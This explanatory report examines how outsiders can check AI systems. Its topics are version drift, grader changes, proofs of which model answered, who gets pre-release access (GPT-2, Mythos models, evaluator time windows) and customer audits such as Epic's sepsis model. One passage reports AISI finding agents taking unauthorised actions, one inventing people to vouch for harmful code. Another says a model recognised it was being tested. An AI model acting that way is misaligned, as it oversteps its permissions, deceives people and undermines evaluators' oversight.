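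Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that this test, which used only primes, measured a change in behaviour and not a loss of ability. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score on a primes-only test and one that always answers "composite" gets zero, although neither can tell primes from composites.

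Chen and his co-authors then added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. The table shows accuracy on this mixed set, both with a plain question and with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | March, plain | March, step by step | June, plain | June, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5% | 49.6% | 60.4% | 76.2% |

GPT-4's fall from 84.0% to 51.1% is far too large to be chance (z is about 16). The March score also answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a version that called almost everything prime would have scored only about 50%. But the rest of the table supports their reading. When the prompt didn't tell GPT-4 to reason, its score fell by less than nine points. Most of the larger drop came from the June version ignoring the instruction to reason, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to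 about four. It called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% on this set. GPT-3.5 improved over the same three months.

The coding test had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as the model returned it. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stop the program from running. A user can delete the marks, but the test did not check whether the program was correct without them.

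The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed a lot in three months, but only weak evidence that the model lost the ability to do these tasks. To show lost ability, a tester would have to try other prompts, or fine-tune the model, and still fail to recover the old performance. The distinction matters less for repeating a test, because a result from March did not hold in June in either case. Software that relied on the old format would also have broken.

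It is less clear how large such changes usually are. *ChatLog* (2023) saved ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and some monthly. Chen and colleagues describe the shifts *ChatLog* found on common benchmarks as small, mostly below 5%, so the prime number test may be an extreme case.

### When the grading tool changes

A tester can also get a different score for the same text if she uses a hosted model to grade it. Many researchers used the Perspective API, a free Google service that scores text for toxicity, to measure how offensive a language model was. Google regularly retrains the model behind the API. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took the saved outputs of the language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark from Stanford University, and rescored them with a newer version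 of the API. The ranking of the models changed, although their outputs were the same.

Researchers who compared toxicity scores copied from an older paper with new scores of their own may therefore have credited a model with an improvement that came from a change in the grading. This is easy to correct if the older outputs were saved, because anyone can score the old and new outputs together on the same day, but it can't be corrected this way if only the scores were published.

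### Dated versions, transcripts and retired models

The simplest precaution is to test a dated version, which has its release date in its name and which the provider promises not to update. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions only because OpenAI kept both running. Dated versions expire, though, and are mainly available through APIs. Consumer chatbot users normally get whatever version the company is running that day. The promise not to update a dated version may also cover only its weights, so the provider could still change a filter or the hardware.

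If the transcripts are saved with the full prompts, replies, dates and settings, another pharmacist can check whether the grading was fair, or apply a stricter rule, years after the provider has switched the model off. But she has to trust that the transcripts are real, and she can't ask the model new questions to find out whether a slightly different wording would have produced a safe dose.

Providers could solve more of the problem by keeping old models longer. Storage is cheap, since even Llama 3.1 405B fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping a model ready to answer is expensive because it ties up chips that could serve paying customers. A provider could avoid much of this cost by loading a retired model for a few days a year and running all the researchers' requests together. But it would still decide who gets access, and it may not want anyone to explore an old model's weaknesses. Researchers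 can run downloadable weights without needing the provider to serve the model or approve their access, so these weights are the natural choice for a fixed reference.

### Testing whether two APIs serve the same model

A tester can sometimes check statistically whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect several replies to the same prompts from an API and from a trusted copy of the model. Two copies of the same model will give different replies because of random sampling, so the test compares how similar replies are within each collection and between the two. If replies from different collections are less alike than replies from the same collection, by more than chance would explain, the API is probably serving something else. With about ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected 77% of the alterations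 they tried, such as lower-precision weights.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A company may openly use lower precision or adjust a model for its customers, so a difference doesn't prove cheating. But two researchers who report results for "Llama" from different services may have tested systems that behave differently.

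The method needs a trustworthy reference. For a closed model, the only reference is an earlier set of replies from the same provider, which can reveal a change but can't show which version was the advertised one. It is also hard to catch a provider that substitutes another model for only a few requests. More precise checks compare traces of the model's internal calculations, but as Song notes, the checker then needs the weights, the complete prompt and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices). Customers of a closed model don't have this information, so they can't run these checks.

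### Cryptographic proof of which model answered

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced a reply without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic idea. The provider first publishes a commitment, a piece of data tied to one exact set of weights but which does not disclose them. For each reply, it can produce a mathematical proof that the committed model generated it. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, and a proof for a different model would fail.

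This would also help outside evaluators, who can't normally confirm that the model they tested is the one the public later gets (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). If the company published the commitment when the model was tested, users could check that later replies came from the same weights.

Anthropic and its academic and industry partners tried the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. One Nvidia H100 chip handled about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. According to Pogorelec, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

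That overhead rules out a proof for every chatbot conversation, but a test needs far fewer proofs. If the pharmacist's questions and answers fitted into 1,024 tokens each, one chip could process all 3,000 in about eight hours. She would have to ask for the proofs after receiving the replies, because otherwise the company could use the advertised model for her and a cheaper one for everybody else.

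*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, describes further limits of FlashProve. FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens. By default, a proof covers only one token, the most probable one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes.

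FlashProve's proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. Exact proofs need integer arithmetic, so FlashProve converts the model into an integer-only version. On two collections of text, this version disagreed with the ordinary 16-bit model about the most probable next token at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would contain no disagreements, if they occurred independently. An honest company therefore has to serve the integer version or accept a looser check.

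Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the random choices. For a model with 32 billion weights and a text of 4,096 tokens, this takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which costs about six cents. But the integer version of the model that Sable uses differs from the original at 13.7% of positions, and each proof leaks a little information about the weights. An outsider could learn the weights after about 20,000 proofs, so at present Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

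Other researchers check only a sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) cut the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds this way, but with a weaker guarantee. Song's design samples the ordinary model's calculations, so it doesn't need an integer version. If half of the work behind a reply is faulty, 20 random checks will all miss it only about once in a million times. Smaller amounts of cheating are harder to find. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work takes 2,073 checks instead of 315.

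A proof of where a transcript's replies came from can make the transcript credible long after the provider has retired the model, because readers don't have to take the tester's word. But to get replies to new questions, someone still has to keep the old weights and let other people use them.

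## Who can test a system before its general release?

A pharmacist without early access can test a chatbot only once it is open to everyone, and by then patients may already be following its advice. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a system earlier. In a well-documented early case, OpenAI decided who would get its language model GPT-2 when it released the model in 2019.

### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

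OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In February 2019, the company announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses, and publish a much smaller one instead. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use the withheld model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse.

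The first public version of GPT-2 had 124 million parameters, and the full model had 1.5 billion. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, its staff monitored online forums for misuse. They found people discussing misuse who seemed to lack the skill to carry it out, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. They couldn't observe governments or sophisticated criminals in the same way. It is therefore unclear whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

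The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected at the time that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. Outsiders could test the small model, but they could learn little from it about how a model twelve times larger would behave.

Four research institutions got access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's articles, the Middlebury Institute looked at how terrorists might use it, the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of readers in one Cornell group found the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% describes the model with human help.

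OpenAI also published a generic version of the contract it offered to partners, and such terms are rarely public. A partner could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. It had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send in any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It could publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Under the contract, then, OpenAI could not block a finding just because it was embarrassing, but OpenAI would have judged what was unsafe, and either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

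*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 without asking OpenAI, which was still withholding the original. The students had no experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, as OpenAI had. The training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's in most of the standard test collections, and they put the weights online.

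The copy was not exact. The students never learned how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and OpenAI did not answer their questions. One rebuilder admitted in an *Addendum* that his model differed from GPT-2 because he lacked the details, and that he had let training and test data mix, which inflates scores. Outsiders can use a rebuilt model to study what a system of that size can do, but not to check whether OpenAI's reports about the original were accurate.

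By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer viable because a motivated group could repeat the work anyway. OpenAI released the full model in November and, in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, presented it partly as a test case of a complete staged release for other developers to learn from.

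Nobody could rebuild a leading model of 2026 for $50,000. Outsiders now depend much more on being let in.

### Who gets in early

Developers let in three groups before general release, for different reasons.

*Waitlist users* apply, and the developer approves them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the nearest current example, two verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for capabilities that ordinary customers don't get. Approved users pay by the token and use the model for their own work. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor safety. They may find faults and can normally talk about them, unless their terms require confidentiality. But they are customers, and the rules against attacking the safeguards still apply to them unless the developer makes an exception.

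The developer usually picks *partners* for the work they do, rather than taking applications, and agrees with each one how it may use the model. Partners differ in what they may publish. OpenAI's research partners for GPT-2 needed approval for each paper, while a company that uses a model to find flaws in its own software may publish the repairs and say nothing about the model. Partners may have a business interest in the developer's success.

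*Evaluators* get access to a system so they can test it. They include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. The developer invites them and decides how long they have and which version they test, which is sometimes one without safeguards. Their findings often appear as a few paragraphs in the developer's system card (its published report on the model), and some evaluators also publish their own reports. A few evaluators now work inside the companies, under different terms.

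In every case, the developer chooses who gets early access, and it can choose differently next time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the worry that auditors could lose their early access if they share unflattering outputs, and suggests that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access. It is very hard to measure how much this worry affects what evaluators report, because those who soften a finding have no reason to mention it. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a developer that looks for people who are easy to work with will end up with fewer critics.

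People who cannot test a system before its release still hear the developer's claims about it. Customers, journalists and governments respond to an announcement within days, long before anyone without a stake in the system has tested it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic explained in the system card that the main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

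In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. They report that it found thousands of serious flaws in total. They also repeated an earlier test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

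More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic kept the details secret and admitted that this made some claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, it published a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a document) for some of the secret reports. It promised to replace each hash with the report itself within 135 days of telling the software maker about the flaw. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic had the report in April and has not changed it since. This is good evidence about those particular flaws, but it can't confirm the total of several thousand, because Anthropic published hashes for only some of them.

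Security contractors paid by Anthropic checked the model's severity ratings in 198 reports and agreed exactly with 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues project from this that the remaining reports include more than a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic sends the reports that look most severe to its reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

Anthropic gave outside partners access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive use, with up to $100 million in credits. Its *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Another of the launch partners, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is part of Amazon, which AP calls Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*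 (2026) explains that AWS also offered the model to its own customers, but only those on an approved list.

Security companies without access tried to check the claims with the models they had. They could use only the examples that software makers had already fixed, because the details of those were public. The table shows their results on two of Anthropic's best-known examples, a flaw in FreeBSD and the old one in OpenBSD.

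| Tester | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, of the company AISLE | The relevant code, picked out for them, with hints | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No fully correct answer from 5 models | No fully correct answer from 5 models |
| Semgrep | Only the faulty function | The 3 leading commercial models recognised it every time | Very few complete answers |
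| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model first split into sections | Both models found it in 3 of 3 runs | Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |

These results look contradictory, and the companies drew opposite conclusions from them. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that small, cheap models can do much of the same analysis and that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* makes a similar case, although its models only partly found two of the five flaws it tried. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) argues in response that most of the work is pointing a model at the right lines of code.

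Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's, probably because Vidoc had the model divide the file and then sent a separate agent to examine each part. One failed attempt with a public model is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Three successes in three runs are also limited evidence that it can do the task reliably, because a model with a true success rate of only 37% would get that result about 5% of the time. The testers also already knew which file had a flaw, whereas Mythos Preview had to search OpenBSD for it, in about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000.

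The models also raised false alarms. A reader pointed out that one of Fort's models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after the repair. Fort then gave the repaired code to six models, three times each, and four of them called it vulnerable in at least two of the three runs. A tool like that would find the real flaw, but its users would have trouble telling it apart from the false reports.

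All three companies sell security products, so each had something to gain from its conclusion. More fundamentally, none of them could run Mythos Preview. They could investigate whether other models could match its published results, which matters for deciding whether to restrict Mythos Preview, but they could not check the thousands of findings that Anthropic kept secret.

People who could use the model provided better evidence. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission), collects several results. The security company XBOW called Mythos Preview a major advance at finding flaws in source code. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, the model took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, against one or two for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Firefox's developers credited it with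 finding 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April. But it found only one minor flaw in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, and cURL's maintainer called the launch a marketing stunt. The essay seems right to conclude that Mythos Preview was probably much better than other models at finding and exploiting new flaws, but not much better than GPT-5.5 at hacking in general.

The UK institute, AISI, ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute thinks the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no defenders and raised no alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended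 one.

A month later, the institute tested a newer version with the same name, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second network that the older one had failed on, which makes a real improvement more likely.

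By May, people outside Anthropic had confirmed much of its account. Most of the strongest evidence came from people to whom Anthropic had given access.

### Washington takes over the list

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the federal government may examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. AP reported that participation was voluntary and the process still unfinished. (The order's legal force is a matter for a later section.)

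The same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes in their joint system card as one model in two configurations. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and went only to trusted partners. Within days, Anthropic took both offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

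On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the government's request, limited it to about 20 government-approved customers, which it did not name. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the normal procedure and expected a wider release within weeks. A few hours later Anthropic said the government had allowed it to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline.

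ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes the security expert Alex Stamos. He had reviewed an Amazon analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. The public couldn't weigh his finding against the government's reasons because Fable was no longer available to test.

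AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports a complaint from Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The proposal for a staged release board had also recommended that someone other than the developer choose the early users, but it called for a neutral board that would bring in a wide range of testers. The government was instead choosing customers, and neither it nor OpenAI had published the list.

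Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AISI, although comparable US organisations did get it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays the *Financial Times*, reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In one case, an agent tried to get a real open-source project to accept harmful code by inventing people to vouch for it, but a human rejected the code. The institute had turned on internet access and disabled the developer's safeguards, and it said that normal use would be different. Anthropic accepted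 that its model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened security.

Nothing in these reports shows that Anthropic excluded the institute because of this finding. The pause for security reasons or US policy could explain the exclusion. But the episode shows why the selection problem is hard to eliminate. When a developer can withdraw access without giving a reason, an evaluator who loses access after publishing an unfavorable finding can't know whether the finding was the cause.

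On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that neither company had confirmed the request when asked.

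In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and points out that the UK institute has more capacity overall than its US counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex blames the voluntary arrangement itself, because the institute cannot require companies to submit their models. Both points seem right. Tests before release will probably be worse if the most capable tester has to wait for a less capable one, and the institute cannot change that.

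The institute's loss of access was temporary. On 1 December 2026 it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. With their safeguards off, both models had beaten its hardest simulated network. Both were already public when the results came out, so the results don't show whether the institute had access to them before release.

### How long evaluators get

Evaluators may be invited only days before the launch, far less than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. Under AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The table lists the main testing periods, with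 rough conversions into working days.

| Model | Evaluator | Stated window | Working days | Where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Invited outside testers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates | About 50 | System card |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | 5 | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 | System card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Mostly one week | 5 | METR's report |
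| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 to 15 | System card, METR's report |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | 15 | METR's report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | 10 | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | 6 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week | 5 | System card |
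| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | System card |

Only GPT-4o's testers clearly had more than 20 working days, and they saw a series of unfinished versions. Among the later models, GPT-5 comes closest. METR received it on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 working days before its launch on 7 August, but did its work in three weeks. Two accounts of the same evaluation of o3 and o4-mini differ, so the other figures may also depend on who counted and how.

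The list leaves out evaluations of undisclosed length, which may have been longer or shorter. Half of the models also came out before the Code, which dates from July 2025. A week may also be enough to run existing tests.

The executive order gives the US government at most 30 days for a review, or about 21 working days. The Code sets a minimum of 20 working days, so the longest review under the order would last about as long as the shortest period the Code allows.

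Outside testers with early access may still have too little time to assess a model before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time.

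*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical commentary on the system card, attributes the decision to the model's awareness that it was being tested. The two explanations are compatible. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour in that test means little, and the evaluator has to build a more convincing one, which takes more than a few days.

Apollo's refusal was more useful to readers than a hasty pass would have been, because it showed them that an important test had no result. One complaint in the commentary is that this is treated as a footnote in the system card. Anthropic released the model anyway, and an evaluator who works by invitation cannot delay a launch.

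### Time to repair against loss of scrutiny

The best argument for limited release is that it gives developers time to repair their software before attackers can use the same model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools did, but they worry about the period before then. The best evidence that the head start helped comes from Firefox, whose developers made 271 repairs, more than the number of security flaws they had fixed in the previous 15 months.

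Some practitioners agreed. Semgrep's *Mythos*, written by someone with a background in this kind of attack, welcomed the restrictions because recent models had given attackers a big advantage.

But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them. A few extra weeks therefore help only if somebody uses them to write and install repairs. More people could do this when Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, but small projects and public services outside the group still had to wait. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that a single company is deciding which infrastructure gets protected first, and that if it overlooks the software in a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision will suffer the consequences.

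The head start also ends when somebody else builds a similar model. With GPT-2, that took about six months. With Mythos Preview, the length of the head start depends on the skill, because GPT-5.5 was already public and about as good at general hacking, though apparently well behind at building attacks from newly found flaws. If Fort and Vidoc are right about how much public models can do, the restriction gave a shorter head start than Anthropic hoped.

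Withholding a model from general release also reduces scrutiny, in some ways that are easy to overlook. Anthropic runs a bounty programme that pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, but the Mythos Preview system card says the programme would use generally available models. The people best at breaking safeguards therefore couldn't test the ones on its most capable model.

A developer can avoid part of this loss by releasing the same model in two forms, as Anthropic did again with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anyone can test Fable for bias, false medical advice or invented sources, and most of the results should hold for Mythos too. But the public can't test the dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, but a member of the public who tried to repeat the test on Fable would run into its safeguards.

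A developer can restrict customers' access without restricting evaluators' access to the same degree. After Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, around 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview. A dozen university or non-profit teams, vetted in the same way and free to publish once fixes were released, would have added little to the risk of misuse. They would use the model through an API, so they couldn't leak its weights. Weights can leak in other kinds of staged release. Solaiman notes that those of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

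The main objection is that testing can do damage, as the UK institute found when an agent approached a real open-source project. The risk is a good reason to require secure test environments, and it may mean only well-equipped teams can run the most dangerous tests. It is a much weaker reason for limiting those teams to three days or letting the developer alone choose them.

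## Who can audit a system sold only to businesses?

Developers that sell software only to businesses may never open it to the public. A hospital, court or employer buys the software and runs it on patients, defendants or job applicants, who have no account and often don't know that they have a score. These people can't test the system because they can't choose the inputs or see anybody else's results. A rejected applicant knows only her own outcome and can't calculate a failure rate from it.

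The vendor has the software, the training data and its own test results, while the customer has the outcomes, such as which patients fell ill. To measure accuracy, an auditor has to match each person's score with their outcome, but does not need to see inside the model. The customer can do this itself, and so can researchers who obtain its records. A vendor can also pay an auditor and give them access, and a regulator can demand documents or require an audit.

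### Contracts that forbid publishing results

A customer that finds a fault may not be free to tell anyone. Some software licences contain an anti-benchmark clause, which forbids the buyer from publishing test results without the vendor's consent. It is also called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Oracle's product performed poorly in his comparison of database programs in the early 1980s. Oracle then added a ban on publishing benchmarks to its licence, and other database companies did the same.

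A contract clause that lets a vendor block publication of test results can suppress accurate tests as well as bad ones. Vendors can argue that outsiders may set a product up badly and publish misleading numbers. That does happen, but a vendor can answer a bad test in public. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using such a clause, ruling that the wording could mislead customers. Since 2020, US federal rules have also limited how far makers of certified health-record software can restrict what customers say about it. Nobody knows how common these clauses are in AI contracts, because most of those contracts are confidential.

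### A hospital checks its vendor's figures

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's risk scores with patients' outcomes at their own hospital, Michigan Medicine. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019.

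Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it sent alerts for 18% of all patients, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. By these figures, only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

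Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that ordinary doctors and nurses would use a higher one with fewer false alarms. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed at least as many cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That would be a benefit, though those patients were only 7% of the sepsis cases and about one in 38 of the patients who triggered alerts.

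A more convincing explanation for the gap is that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. One of the study's authors, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

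Researchers later found that the model did no better than chance when they used only data from before a patient had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The first version used antibiotics as an input, so it was probably detecting in part that a doctor already suspected an infection.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own patient data. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that it had begun work on this version in February 2021. The Michigan study appeared that June, so its publication can't have prompted the revision.

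*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same patients at four US health systems, covering 227,091 hospital encounters. The table shows its results beside those of the original study. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the fairest comparison is between the second and third columns.

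| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 1, four systems | Version 2, four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, outside researchers | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| AUC, Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (threshold set to give this) | 60% (threshold set to give this) |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | About 12% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

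The new version was better at every site, and this time the customers' results roughly agreed with Epic's. But at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital needed a score threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so hospitals can't simply copy each other's settings.

The results may also overstate how well the model performs. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores that early. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study counted as signs of sepsis. The researchers think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived.

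An audit by a customer can therefore be large and independent and need little extra access, since the hospitals already had the scores and the outcomes. But it requires a customer able and willing to do it. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them locally. In August 2025, three years after the new version came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

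### Journalists work from court records

If the customer is a public body, outsiders may be able to get the data under freedom-of-information law. COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), kept the formula secret, but *Machine Bias* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, examined the program using records from Broward County, Florida.

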